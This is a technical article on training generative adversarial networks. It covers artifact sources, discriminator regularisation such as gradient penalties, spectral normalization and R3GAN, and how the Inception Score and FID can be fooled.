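Steadier training did not improve the images, which is some evidence against the missing equilibrium being the cause of most of the remaining defects. A gradient penalty at its usual strength of 10 prevented the breakdown but lowered the inception score by 45 per cent. At a strength of 1, the weakest setting that still prevented a sudden breakdown, the score was 20 per cent lower. Slowing the generator's learning postponed the breakdown, in some cases by over 100,000 steps, while quality stayed level or slowly declined. These results do not rule the explanation out, because steady training is not the same as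 equilibrium and a gradient penalty also limits the feedback the discriminator can give the generator.

Unfinished training is a weaker explanation for the artifacts that StyleGAN2 generators share. If artifacts depended only on when training stopped, independent generators should have had different ones. Unfinished training could still produce the same artifacts every time if networks always learned certain details last, most plausibly the finest details of an image.

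### Errors in the finest detail

Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry changes from one pixel to the next. In photographs, the waves get much weaker as the frequency rises, but in images from many GANs they stop weakening at the highest frequencies. The error is hard for people to see, but *Watch your Up-Convolution* (Durall, Keuper and Keuper, 2020) used it to detect generated faces with up to 100 per cent accuracy on public test collections.

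They traced the error to upsampling, the generator's enlargement steps. A common method, transposed convolution, inserts zeros between the existing values and then applies a learned filter. The row 5, 5, 5 becomes 5, 0, 5, 0, 5, 0. A filter with the weights 0.5, 1, 0.5 then replaces each value with the sum of itself and half of each neighbour. An original value stays at 1 × 5 = 5, and an inserted zero becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5, so the row is smooth again. If training leaves the middle weight at 1.1, the row becomes 5.5, 5, 5.5, 5. In two dimensions this alternation is a checkerboard pattern, at the highest frequency the image can hold.

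To show that the cause lay in the upsampling, Durall and colleagues removed the discriminator. They trained an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image and then reconstructs it, to restore half-size photographs to full size, with squared pixel error as the only loss. Transposed convolution still added excess high frequencies, while interpolation, which fills the gaps with values from neighbouring pixels, left too few. An extra loss that compared the frequencies with those of real images could not correct the frequency error with 3-by-3-pixel filters, but greatly reduced it with three layers of 5-by-5 filters.

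Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, found a simpler repair. They reasoned that only the last upsampling step could be directly responsible for errors at the highest frequencies, because only that step works at full resolution. They replaced it in three kinds of GAN without changing the loss or the discriminator's architecture. All the versions that inserted zeros had the error, while 22 of the 24 that used interpolation avoided it, with a similar FID. They judged whether the error was present by looking at plots of the frequencies, but a separate test supported their judgement. A detector trained on images from the original models caught between 68 and 99.9 per cent of faces from the other versions that inserted zeros, and less than half a per cent of those from the versions that used interpolation.

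The repair does not work in every GAN. In StarGAN, which alters existing photographs, copying the nearest value did not remove the error, and only bilinear interpolation, which averages neighbouring values, avoided it. Chandrasegaran and colleagues present their results as proof that the error is not inherent in GANs, and do not claim to have found a universal cure.

Changing one step in the generator while keeping the same type of discriminator is good evidence that upsampling creates the error, but it does not explain why training fails to remove the error. The filter in the example needed only a small correction to its middle weight, and a discriminator that penalised the checkerboard would have given the generator a gradient in the right direction.

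### Testing each network alone

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, tested the generator and discriminator separately. To test the generator, they paired ten random inputs with ten images and trained a small version of ProGAN's generator to reproduce each image from its input, using squared pixel error instead of a discriminator. Some of the images were artificial, with equally strong waves at a low and a high frequency.

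Generators that upsampled by interpolation learned the low frequency first, and those using bilinear interpolation struggled with the high frequency throughout training. Generators that upsampled by inserting zeros learned both at about the same speed but produced checkerboards. When Schwarz and colleagues added a loss sensitive to weak frequencies, the learned filters removed most of the checkerboard. The generator could therefore mostly avoid checkerboards when its feedback penalised them.

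This result also limits what the autoencoder experiment can prove. Durall and colleagues removed the discriminator, but they replaced it with squared pixel error, which has the same weakness. Losing a faint wave barely raises this error, because losing a wave with a hundredth of the amplitude adds only a ten-thousandth as much.

Schwarz and colleagues tested the discriminator without a generator. They started with ten sets of adjustable pixels, assigned each to one real photograph or artificial image, and moved the pixels along the gradient of a discriminator that trained at the same time. No upsampling took place, so any flaw in the result had to come from the discriminator's feedback or the training process.

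On the artificial images, the pixels acquired the low and the high frequency at about the same pace. The discriminator thus gave poor guidance on weak waves of any frequency, not on high frequencies in general. In photographs the high frequencies are the weak ones, which makes the discriminator appear insensitive to fine detail in general.

The feedback also created artifacts. Discriminators usually shrink an image as it passes through their layers, and all three shrinking methods the researchers tried left visible distortions in the adjusted pixels. A discriminator that did not shrink the image guided the pixels closer to the photographs. On faces, it reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel accuracy where higher is better) of 28.1, compared with 24.2 to 25.5 for the others. The test used ten images, far fewer than a real GAN trains on, and a generator cannot set each pixel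 independently, so the same distortions may not appear at full scale.

StyleGAN2 provides evidence from full-scale training. Its generator upsamples by bilinear interpolation, which should leave too few high frequencies, but its images have an excess at the very highest frequencies, so upsampling alone cannot explain the problem. Adding a second discriminator that examined only the images' frequencies reduced the excess in some datasets but did not eliminate the errors.

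### Removing artifacts from a finished generator

Another way to locate a fault is to alter a generator after training. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) looked for the parts of ProGAN that produced visible artifacts. One layer has 512 units, each computing one feature map. For each unit, they displayed the ten images, out of 1,000, in which it was most active. A person needed about ten minutes to pick out 20 units whose images had obvious defects.

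They then set those 20 units to zero and generated the images again. For images in which the units had been highly active, FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4 per cent of the time, compared with 49.9 per cent for the random change.

Part of the generator caused the artifacts, and the rest of the network could produce a better scene without it, so the architecture did not make these defects unavoidable. Training had failed to find a simple change that improved the images by both human judgement and FID. If the discriminator's score also rose after the repair, the generator's updates had missed an available improvement; otherwise, the discriminator had a quirk. Bau and colleagues concentrated on the generator and did not determine which was the case.

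Switching off units does not remove every artifact cleanly. When Tousi and colleagues tried it on ProGAN's church images, it could leave a hole in a wall or a fault in the texture. Switching off more units shrank a stain in one picture but damaged the trees and the building. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* reports that many units mix several features, so a unit that contributes to a defect may also produce a part of the image worth keeping. A small training step that weakened such a unit could lower the score even if a better configuration of the whole network existed.

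### How the blame divides

For the artifacts whose origin researchers have traced, the evidence best supports the generator as the source. Changing its normalisation removed StyleGAN's droplets, and changing its last upsampling step removed most of the frequency errors, both without improving the discriminator. But it is usually too strong to say that the generator cannot avoid an artifact. Generators stopped producing checkerboards and the artifacts that classifiers detected once their loss penalised them, and people could switch off some defects by hand. It is less clear whether a generator could avoid all detectable artifacts at once, because each group of generators that Pathak and Dufour trained replaced the old artifacts with new ones.

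The discriminator's main fault is failing to correct such errors. The clearest measured case is its poor guidance on weak frequencies, which is at least close to a blind spot, although stronger waves of the same frequency were corrected. The evidence that it rewards unrealistic features during normal training is weaker. StyleGAN3's scores for colour and hair suggest that it might, but they may partly reflect what the generator produced too rarely. BigGAN's discriminator certainly had false preferences, but they caused damage when it stopped learning.

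BigGAN did not reach equilibrium, and many other GANs probably don't either, but this is the weakest explanation for particular artifacts. It does not predict which defects will remain, and the methods that stabilized BigGAN's training lowered the quality of its images. It matters more because it explains why a discriminator can miss a difference between real and generated images that the same kind of network would learn if the generator stopped changing.

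No one has measured experimentally what percentage of the blame belongs to each network, and there may be no single answer, because a checkerboard artifact requires both a generator that produces it and feedback that doesn't correct it. Changing either network can therefore fix it.

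## Which changes to the discriminator give the generator better feedback?

A change to the discriminator helps the generator only if it makes the slope of the discriminator's score a better guide to producing realistic images. Researchers have limited how steep the score can be, changed the loss, given the discriminator several images at once, and built it on networks trained for other tasks. Some of these changes fix one discriminator quirk but introduce another.

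### Keeping the slope from vanishing

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) addresses the vanishing gradient of a near-perfect discriminator by replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance. That distance is the least work needed to rearrange one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If real and generated data lie on parallel lines a distance θ apart, every point must travel θ, so the Wasserstein distance is θ. It shrinks as the lines approach each other, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays constant until they coincide.

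A network can estimate the distance from the formula

W(p_data, p_g) = max_f { E_data[f(x)] − E_g[f(x)] }

Here f ranges over all functions whose value changes by at most one unit for each unit of distance. The network that represents f, called the critic, outputs any real number instead of a probability. For the two lines, the best critic slopes towards the real line at a rate of 1, however far away the generated line is. Training the critic more therefore makes the gradient more accurate instead of destroying it, and Arjovsky and colleagues updated the critic five times for each generator update.

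The limit on the critic's slope is difficult to enforce. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) showed that, on small artificial datasets, clipped critics learned very simple functions that missed much of the shape of the data. A change meant to fix flat scores had therefore left the critic unable to detect some of the generator's errors. Clipping also made gradients grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer. Halving a gradient at each of 12 layers leaves about 0.02 per cent of it, while doubling it at each layer makes it about 4,000 times larger.

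Gulrajani and colleagues replaced clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²], where x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)G(z)

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" adds a penalty, λ(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)² with λ = 10, to the discriminator's loss. The point x̂ lies at a random position on the line between a real image x and a generated image G(z), and ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the steepness of the discriminator's score there. The penalty pulls the steepness towards 1, its value along such lines for an ideal discriminator under the Wasserstein loss. The paper tested the method on 200 architectures, drawn at random from variations on DCGAN and each trained on small ImageNet pictures. With the Wasserstein loss and the penalty, 189 reached an inception score above 5, compared with 42 for the standard loss. The paper chose the range of architectures to show the method at its best. The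 penalty made training more reliable, but where an architecture worked with both losses, the images were of comparable quality.

A gradient penalty controls the slope only around the points where the program measures it, and those points move as the generator changes. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, limit the slope everywhere by dividing each layer's weight matrix by a single number:

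W̄ = W / σ(W)

σ(W) is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen any input. After the division no layer can lengthen its input at all, so the raw score cannot change faster than the image does.

Spectral normalization also leaves the discriminator free to use many features. Suppose a layer responds to two features with strengths s₁ and s₂, and a cruder method fixes s₁² + s₂² at 2. The layer can respond to both with strength 1, or to one with strength 1.41 and ignore the other. The stronger response separates the images better along that feature, so training tends to make the discriminator ignore the other. Spectral normalization limits only the larger strength, here to 1, so both can equal 1. As predicted, Miyato and colleagues found that clipping and a related method, weight normalization, had concentrated the layers' responses in a few directions in trained discriminators, while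 spectral normalization had spread them out. They also compared FID on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a more varied collection of small photographs.

| Method | FID on CIFAR-10 | FID on STL-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Weight normalization | 34.7 | 73.4 |
| Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty | 40.2 | 55.1 |
| Spectral normalization | 29.3 | 53.1 |
| Orthonormal regularization | 29.0 | 46.7 |

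Orthonormal regularization pushes the discriminator to use every direction equally, and in some tests it did as well as spectral normalization or better. On the full ImageNet, however, the inception score with orthonormal regularization stopped improving after about 20,000 steps, while the score with spectral normalization kept rising. Networks without normalization collapsed at the start of training.

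### Letting the generator come to rest

A usable slope can still push the generator past the right answer once it gets there. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this with a GAN that has one weight in each network. The only real "image" is the number 0, the generator always outputs its weight θ, and the discriminator gives a number x the raw score ψx. If θ starts at 1, the discriminator makes ψ negative so that smaller numbers score higher, and the generator moves towards 0. But ψ keeps getting more negative until θ reaches 0, so the slope is steepest just as the generator arrives. The generator overshoots, and the process repeats on the other side. With very small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, so the two weights circle the solution forever, as in Goodfellow's two-player game.

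Their remedy is to penalize any slope at all at the real images (R1) or at the generated ones (R2):

R1 = (γ/2) E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²]

R2 = (γ/2) E_g[‖∇D(x)‖²]

In the one-weight example, both penalties equal (γ/2)ψ². They pull ψ towards zero, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. With the 2014 loss and γ = 1, the rotation near the solution disappears. Gulrajani and colleagues' penalty instead pulls the discriminator's steepness towards 1, so a slope remains and pushes the generator off a perfect match. Mescheder and colleagues prove that Wasserstein training with a fixed number of critic updates generally fails to settle in this example, and they found the same failure with the gradient penalty.

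For larger networks, they prove that training with R1 or R2 converges if it starts close enough to a solution, the generator can reproduce the data exactly and the discriminator can detect every deviation. None of these conditions is guaranteed in practice. With R1, they could still train a GAN on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) suggests that penalties centred on zero also help the generator cover more of the real data. Under the original loss, the discriminator concentrates on regions where generated images lie close to real ones, and its score can be flat elsewhere. The penalty encourages slopes of similar size across the real data, which can guide the generator towards regions it has not yet reached.

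These changes don't guarantee better pictures. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared the leading losses of the time and found that most reached similar scores after enough tuning and restarts. No loss consistently beat the non-saturating one from 2014. The study predates R1 and spectral normalization, but it agrees with the result of Gulrajani and colleagues, whose new loss made many more architectures trainable but did not improve the images from those that already worked.

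### Scoring images in groups

The generator that drew only empty churches still received a score of 0.44 for each image, because the discriminator scored them one at a time. Packing, the method behind PacGAN, gives the discriminator several images together, either all real or all generated. Since a fifth of the real photographs include a person, a group of eight real ones contains no people with probability 0.8⁸, or 0.17. Every generated group contains no people. The optimal score for a group without people is therefore 0.17 / (0.17 + 1), or 0.14, so the discriminator can detect the omission much more reliably from eight images than from one.

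ProGAN and StyleGAN use minibatch standard deviation, a version of minibatch discrimination that takes less compute. The discriminator computes how much its features vary across the batch, averages this into a single number and passes the number to its last layers as an extra input. A batch of near-identical images gives a value close to zero, which a batch of real images never does.

Huang and colleagues collected results for both methods on the stacked digits. Minibatch standard deviation raised the coverage of a small ProGAN only from 857 to 881 of the 1,000 combinations. PacGAN covered 992, compared with 99 for DCGAN and 959 for the Wasserstein loss with gradient penalty. These models differ in more than the discriminator's input, so the figures do not isolate the effect of packing. Still, the small gain for minibatch standard deviation is plausible, because one averaged number can show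 that variety is low but not what is missing.

### R3GAN

R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues released in January 2025, combines the relativistic pairing loss with both R1 and R2. With D now standing for the raw score, the generator minimises

E[log(1 + exp(D(x) − D(G(z))))]

and the discriminator minimises the same expression with the two scores exchanged. A real image x thus enters the generator's loss, but only through its score. The resulting gradient is the slope of D at the generated image multiplied by sigmoid(D(x) − D(G(z))). The discriminator still determines the direction in which the image moves, and the real image affects only how far.

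The distance matters when a generated image has just crossed the boundary between "generated" and "real". If its raw score is 2, the non-saturating loss multiplies the slope by only 0.12, while the pairing loss multiplies it by 0.95 if the paired real image scores 5. The pairing loss therefore keeps pushing the generator to improve even after all its images are just over the boundary, which is the kind of collapse Huang and colleagues designed the loss to prevent. Their comparison of the two losses on the stacked digits, described earlier, used both penalties, and they also ran it with R1 alone.

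| Loss | With R1 only | With R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classic loss | Diverged | 693 combinations |
| Pairing loss | Diverged | 1,000 combinations |

With the pairing loss, the generator also spread its output far more evenly over the combinations, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution fell from 0.93 to 0.08.

R1, which penalizes the discriminator's slope at real images, failed on its own at every strength tested from 0.1 to 100, although in theory it is enough near a solution. In the failed runs, the discriminator's slope at the generated images exploded. Early in training, those images are far from any real one, so R1 hardly restrains the discriminator's score there. R2 restrains the slope at the generated images directly.

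Huang and colleagues stripped StyleGAN2 down to a basic network with R1 regularization, then rebuilt it to find out what a good GAN needs. They trained each version on FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels until its discriminator had received five million real images.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Stripped of its special features | 12.46 |
| With the pairing loss and both penalties | 11.65 |
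| With modern residual blocks in both networks | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped layers in both networks | 7.05 |

After longer training with tuned settings, the final version reached 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Its recall was 0.49 against 0.43, so it also covered more of the data. At 64 by 64 pixels it scored 1.95 in a single pass, while EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79 passes, scored 2.39.

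The new loss accounts for only 0.8 of the 5.4 points gained in the rebuild, but the other changes may also have improved the feedback. The discriminator's architecture is part of the feedback because it determines the slopes between and around the training images, and the last two steps changed both networks. Those steps also made the generator about a fifth larger and the discriminator slightly smaller, so some of the gain probably belongs to the generator. FFHQ is also a weak test of the loss's main benefit, because faces fall into fewer distinct kinds than 1,000 combinations of digits. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making training stable enough to change the architecture at all. Testing that claim directly would require training the new networks with the old loss, which the rebuild did not do.

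### Enlarging one network at a time

Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) provide more direct evidence about the bottleneck in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*. Their GAN, called GAT, uses transformers for both networks, so every part of an image can exchange information with every other part. It works on a compressed version of the image that a pretrained network then decodes. When they enlarged either network alone, FID improved, but enlarging the discriminator clearly helped more. They conclude that the generator's quality depends above all on how well the discriminator models the data, because the generator learns only from the discriminator.

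A second experiment supports the same conclusion. It added a term that makes the discriminator's internal features for real photographs resemble those of DINOv2, a large pretrained feature encoder. The generated images improved substantially, even though the term applies only to the discriminator.

The largest GAT reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels after 60 passes through the data. The best earlier one-step flow model it was compared with needed 240 passes to reach 3.43. Across model sizes, FID fell by about 27 per cent for every doubling of training compute. Other one-step models have since scored better, including one that Park and colleagues trained without a discriminator, which reached 1.19. But GAT's results refute the common belief that GANs do not benefit from scale.

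Other researchers quickly adopted R3GAN's loss. Hyun and colleagues use it in GAT, as do the adversarial flow models of Lin and colleagues and the image renderer in *AgentGarten* (2026). Its penalties take a lot of computation in large networks because training requires differentiating a gradient. GAT and the adversarial flow models therefore estimate the discriminator's slope by comparing its scores for an image and a slightly noisier copy, while *AgentGarten* computes the slope exactly with a shortcut that works when most of the discriminator is frozen.

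### Preventing memorization

A discriminator that memorises its training photographs, as BigGAN's did, can reject new images without learning what makes them unrealistic. Memorising is easier when the dataset is small. Augmentation counters memorisation by randomly shifting, rotating, recolouring or partly covering each image before the discriminator sees it. The program has to alter the generated images in the same way and send the generator's gradient through the alteration. If it altered only the real images, the discriminator would treat rotated pictures as real and the generator would learn to produce them.

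Even with that precaution, an augmentation can leak into the output. If all the real faces are upright and the program rotates every image by a random 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, the discriminator sees each orientation equally often whatever the generator does, so it cannot penalize a generator for drawing every face upside down. If the program rotates only half of the images this way, 62.5 per cent of the real faces are still upright, while 62.5 per cent of that generator's faces are upside down, and the discriminator can penalize the difference. The difference shrinks as the share of rotated images approaches 100 per cent. StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets, therefore starts with little augmentation and increases it only while the discriminator shows signs of overfitting.

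Augmentation helps only if memorization is the problem. Li and colleagues trained their one-step text-to-image generator, ROAD, on 500,000 images and found that its quality eventually declined in a way that resembled overfitting. Adaptive augmentation improved its best FID only slightly, from 14.54 to 14.38, and DiffAugment, another popular scheme, gave 14.46. The decline came instead from the features that the discriminator used.

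### Looking for defects in more places

A single score for a whole image can hide a small defect. A patch discriminator scores many overlapping regions separately, so a smudge that hardly affects the score of the whole image has a large effect on the score of its patch. A U-Net discriminator scores both the whole image and each pixel. A discriminator that examines only small regions cannot detect that two earrings differ. Patch discriminators also miss some local faults. CycleGAN uses them, and its maps still contained the faint pattern that encoded a photograph.

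Using many separate scores also complicates the gradient penalty. The usual shortcut averages the scores and penalizes the slope of the average. If brightening a pixel raises one score at a rate of 10 and lowers another at the same rate, the average does not change and the penalty is zero, although both scores are steep. Li and colleagues penalize the average of the squared slopes instead, which is 100 in this case. This improved ROAD's FID from 12.08 to 11.03.

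Another way to expose a blind spot is to add a discriminator that examines only what the first one misses. In *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation*, Jung and Keuper (2021) reduced each image to a list of its wave strengths at each frequency and gave the list to a second discriminator, which has only 47 weights for a 64-by-64 image. The generator trains on the average of the two losses. The table compares each model without and with the extra discriminator. LSGAN is a GAN with a squared-error loss, and the spectral error is the total difference between the average frequency strengths of real and generated faces.

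| Generator and image width | FID | Spectral error | Accuracy of a separate detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, 64 pixels | 15.3 → 15.6 | 1.29 → 0.04 | 81% → 66% |
| DCGAN, 256 pixels | 20.1 → 20.9 | 9.83 → 0.23 | 96% → 85% |
| LSGAN, 256 pixels | 19.9 → 19.9 | 5.96 → 0.22 | 85% → 72% |
| StyleGAN2, 1,024 pixels | 2.73 → 3.33 | 32.3 → 5.98 | – |

The spectral error is a lenient test because the generator trained against the same list of frequencies. The detector in the last column is a more convincing test because it examines whole images, and it still caught most of the larger fake images. For StyleGAN2, which Jung and Keuper only fine-tuned, the correction came with a worse FID.

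A control experiment indicates that the DCGAN's generator could produce far better frequencies but lacked the feedback to do so. The DCGAN in the table already had extra layers meant to let it repair its frequencies. Those layers alone improved FID but made the frequencies easier to tell from real ones. The score fell from 0.35 to 0.16, on a scale where 0 means that a simple classifier separates real and generated frequencies perfectly and 1 means that it can only guess. Adding the frequency discriminator raised the same generator's score to 0.84.

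Additional inputs can also make the discriminator worse at judging realism. Hyun and colleagues tried giving it the generator's output at several sizes, an established technique, and got the worst FID of the variants they compared. They suspect that the discriminator relied too much on whether the sizes agreed and too little on whether the image looked real. Replacing the smaller copies with noisier ones avoided the problem.

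### Borrowing features from a pretrained network

A discriminator trained from scratch has to learn which image features matter while the generator keeps changing. Projected GAN, introduced in 2021, instead passes every image through a frozen, pretrained feature encoder and trains only small networks, or heads, on the encoder's features. Heads attached at several depths act as several discriminators, some responding to texture and others to content. Vision-aided GAN extends the idea to several pretrained encoders.

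The heads could still rely on a few dominant features. Projected GAN discourages this by mixing the features at random before the heads receive them. It uses the same random mixture throughout training, and Li and colleagues traced ROAD's decline to this fixed mixture. A random mixture amplifies some differences between real and generated images and almost cancels others. In their simplified model, the generator corrects a difference at a rate proportional to the square of its amplification, so a difference passed on at a tenth of the normal strength takes a hundred times as long to correct.

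They checked whether the remaining errors were concentrated where the mixture was weak. At six points in training, they froze the discriminator and replaced its mixture with a new random one. The gap between its average scores for real and generated images dropped from about 5 to about 0, so its ability to tell them apart depended entirely on the mixture it was trained with. They then trained simple classifiers on the mixed features, and these separated real from generated images less well with the training mixture than with a new one. The generator had removed the differences that this discriminator could detect easily and left the rest, so the test measured the discriminator's blind spot fairly directly.

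Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps, with everything else unchanged, lowered FID from 14.54 to 12.08 and prevented the decline in quality late in training. Each new mixture exposes some errors that the previous one hid.

### When a stronger discriminator gives worse feedback

A more powerful discriminator does not always give the generator better feedback. In ROAD, Li and colleagues built the discriminator on three sizes of the DINOv3 encoder. The middle size gave an FID of 12.08 (lower is better), compared with 15.14 for the smallest and 16.33 for the largest. More than doubling the size of convolutional heads raised FID from 19.0 to 21.5. A plain transformer head made training collapse, but one of the same size, with limits on how sharply its output could change with its input, gave the best FID of the heads compared, 14.54.

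This may be partly because a more powerful discriminator reaches near-perfect separation sooner, which leads to the problems described earlier. Li and colleagues attribute their result to the balance between the generator and the discriminator. They say their method improves that balance but does not solve the problem.

GAT benefited from a larger discriminator, but it used R1 and R2 and lowered the learning rate in proportion to the networks' width. Without the lower learning rate, a larger GAT diverged. The two studies differ in too many ways to show exactly when size helps, but in both, extra capacity was useful only with firm control over how steep the discriminator's score was or how fast it changed during training.

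Nearly all of these comparisons rely on FID, which can miss flaws in images. It barely reflected the frequency errors that Jung and Keuper removed. It can also be too favorable to models whose discriminators use a network pretrained on ImageNet, as FID itself does. StyleGAN-XL has such a discriminator, so Hyun and colleagues also compared it with GAT using a version of FID based on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. After 40 passes through the data, GAT was worse than StyleGAN-XL by ordinary FID (2.96 against 2.30) but better by the CLIP version (2.21 against 2.62). ROAD's results also depend on the measure. Its one-step version of the model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a better FID than a four-step rival called SwD (13.73 against 26.56), but SwD scored higher on all three automatic predictors of which pictures people prefer.

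## Can a quality metric guide the generator better than a discriminator?

Developers choose between discriminators largely by comparing the FID of the resulting generators. If FID can identify the better generator, a developer might drop the discriminator and train the generator to lower FID directly. Researchers made this practical in 2026. Their generators improved, but some lowered FID in ways that left visible defects in the images. The most effective remedy reported so far adds a network that keeps learning, much as a discriminator does.

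### The Inception Score

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced an earlier measure, the Inception Score. It relies on Inception, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each generated image x, the network outputs p(y|x), the probability of each class y. Averaging these probabilities over all the generated images gives p(y). The score is

IS = exp(E_x[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y))])

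KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how much one image's class probabilities differ from the average. The score is high when each image clearly belongs to one class and the images together cover many classes. If the network is certain about every image and the images fall evenly into ten classes, the score is 10. The minimum is 1, when all images get the same class probabilities, and the maximum is 1,000.

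The formula does not include real images. A generator that repeated one recognisable image for each class could score 1,000 with almost no variety. *A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) gives an example in which each "image" is a single number. The real data come equally often from two classes, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. The classifier becomes more certain the further a number lies from zero, so the highest-scoring generator outputs infinitely large negative and positive numbers in equal shares. The same kind of error occurred in the two-feature example, where the discriminator's score kept rising beyond the real value.

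Barratt and Sharma then exploited the score with actual images. Their program started from random noise, picked a class and changed every pixel value by 0.001 in whichever direction raised the network's probability for that class. After 100 such steps, it moved on to a new image and the next class. The resulting images scored 986, while real ImageNet photographs score 63 to 66. When the program started from the output of a Wasserstein GAN, the score was 900, and the images looked no more natural than before.

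Small differences in the score are also unreliable. The same CIFAR-10 photographs scored 9.7 with one version of the network and 10.9 with another that classified ImageNet about equally well.

### How FID compares two sets of images

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to bring real images into the comparison. Inception turns each image into 2,048 features, which come from the layer just before its class scores. FID treats the real features and the generated features as two multidimensional bell curves and measures the distance between them:

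FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here μ_r and Σ_r are the mean and covariance of the real features, and μ_g and Σ_g are those of the generated features. The covariance measures how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose half the real values are +1 and half are −1, so their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.

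| Generator's output | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always +1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 70% +1, 30% −1 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Half +1, half −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bell curve around 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

FID penalizes the generator that always outputs +1, whose output a quadratic discriminator could not distinguish from the real data. But it gives a perfect score to the bell curve, although about 38 per cent of its values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no real values.

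Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that for every distribution of features with nonzero variance, a different distribution has an FID of zero from it. One example is the normal distribution with the same mean and covariance or, if the real features are already normally distributed, a set of separate points with that mean and covariance.

FID can therefore miss a difference between real and generated images if it does not change the encoder's features, or if it changes them but leaves their mean and covariance the same.

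### Noise that scores better than photographs

Chen showed that images can get a good FID score without looking realistic. Chen started with 512 noise images of 64 by 64 pixels and adjusted their pixels by gradient descent until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for real photographs outside the reference set (lower is better).

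The score for real photographs is so high because the sample is small. A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 512 images, so the estimates for two sets of real photographs can be expected to be quite different. In Chen's tests on CIFAR-10, the FID between two real sets fell from 24.3 with 2,000 images per set to 1.99 with 25,000. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) also reports that FID clearly separated generated images from real ImageNet photographs only above about 2,000 samples.

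Chen fitted the noise to the accidental features of the same reference set used to score it, which gave the noise another advantage. The experiment shows that images nobody could recognise can have a low FID, but it does not show that noise would beat photographs in a standard evaluation with 50,000 images, where real ImageNet validation photographs score 1.68.

### Features that come from a classifier

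The encoder's blind spots matter even when the sample is large. FID's features are one linear step away from the ImageNet class scores, and ImageNet has no class for people or faces. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi et al. (2022) measured which parts of a generated face affect FID most by adding one image to a set of 49,999 generated images and tracing how strongly each region of the added image influenced the result. The most influential regions were usually outside the face, where the encoder detected objects such as seat belts, bow ties and academic caps.

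FID can be lowered without improving any image. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how often Inception assigned real FFHQ photographs to each class, then selected StyleGAN2 images to match those counts. FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70, an improvement of 11.3 per cent. The same distance computed with CLIP features, which do not come from ImageNet classification, improved by only 0.7 per cent.

This helps explain why FID can favour GANs whose discriminators use a network pretrained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a FastGAN of this type whose FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's, although people rated its images worse.

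### Training on the distance itself

Every term in FID has a gradient, so in principle a generator can train on it. But a reliable estimate of FID takes about 50,000 images, and a training step can usually handle only around 1,000. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on FID estimated from single batches of 1,024 images, and it got worse, with its FID rising from 3.31 to 3.84.

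Their solution, FD-loss, keeps running averages over many batches:

μ_g ← βμ_g + (1 − β)μ_batch

M_g ← βM_g + (1 − β)M_batch

M is the average of the products of each pair of features, and subtracting μ_g μ_gᵀ from it gives the covariance. With β = 0.999, the averages draw on roughly the last thousand batches. The program computes the distance from these averages but sends the gradient back only through the current batch. It computes the statistics of the real images once, beforehand, and uses none of them after that.

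The generator's feedback is still indirect, because it comes from the gradients of a pretrained encoder. But FD-loss scores the whole collection of images instead of one image at a time, so it penalizes a generator that repeats a single image. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B, a small one-step generator, on Inception features, its recall rose from 0.52 to 0.67 and its precision fell from 0.81 to 0.76.

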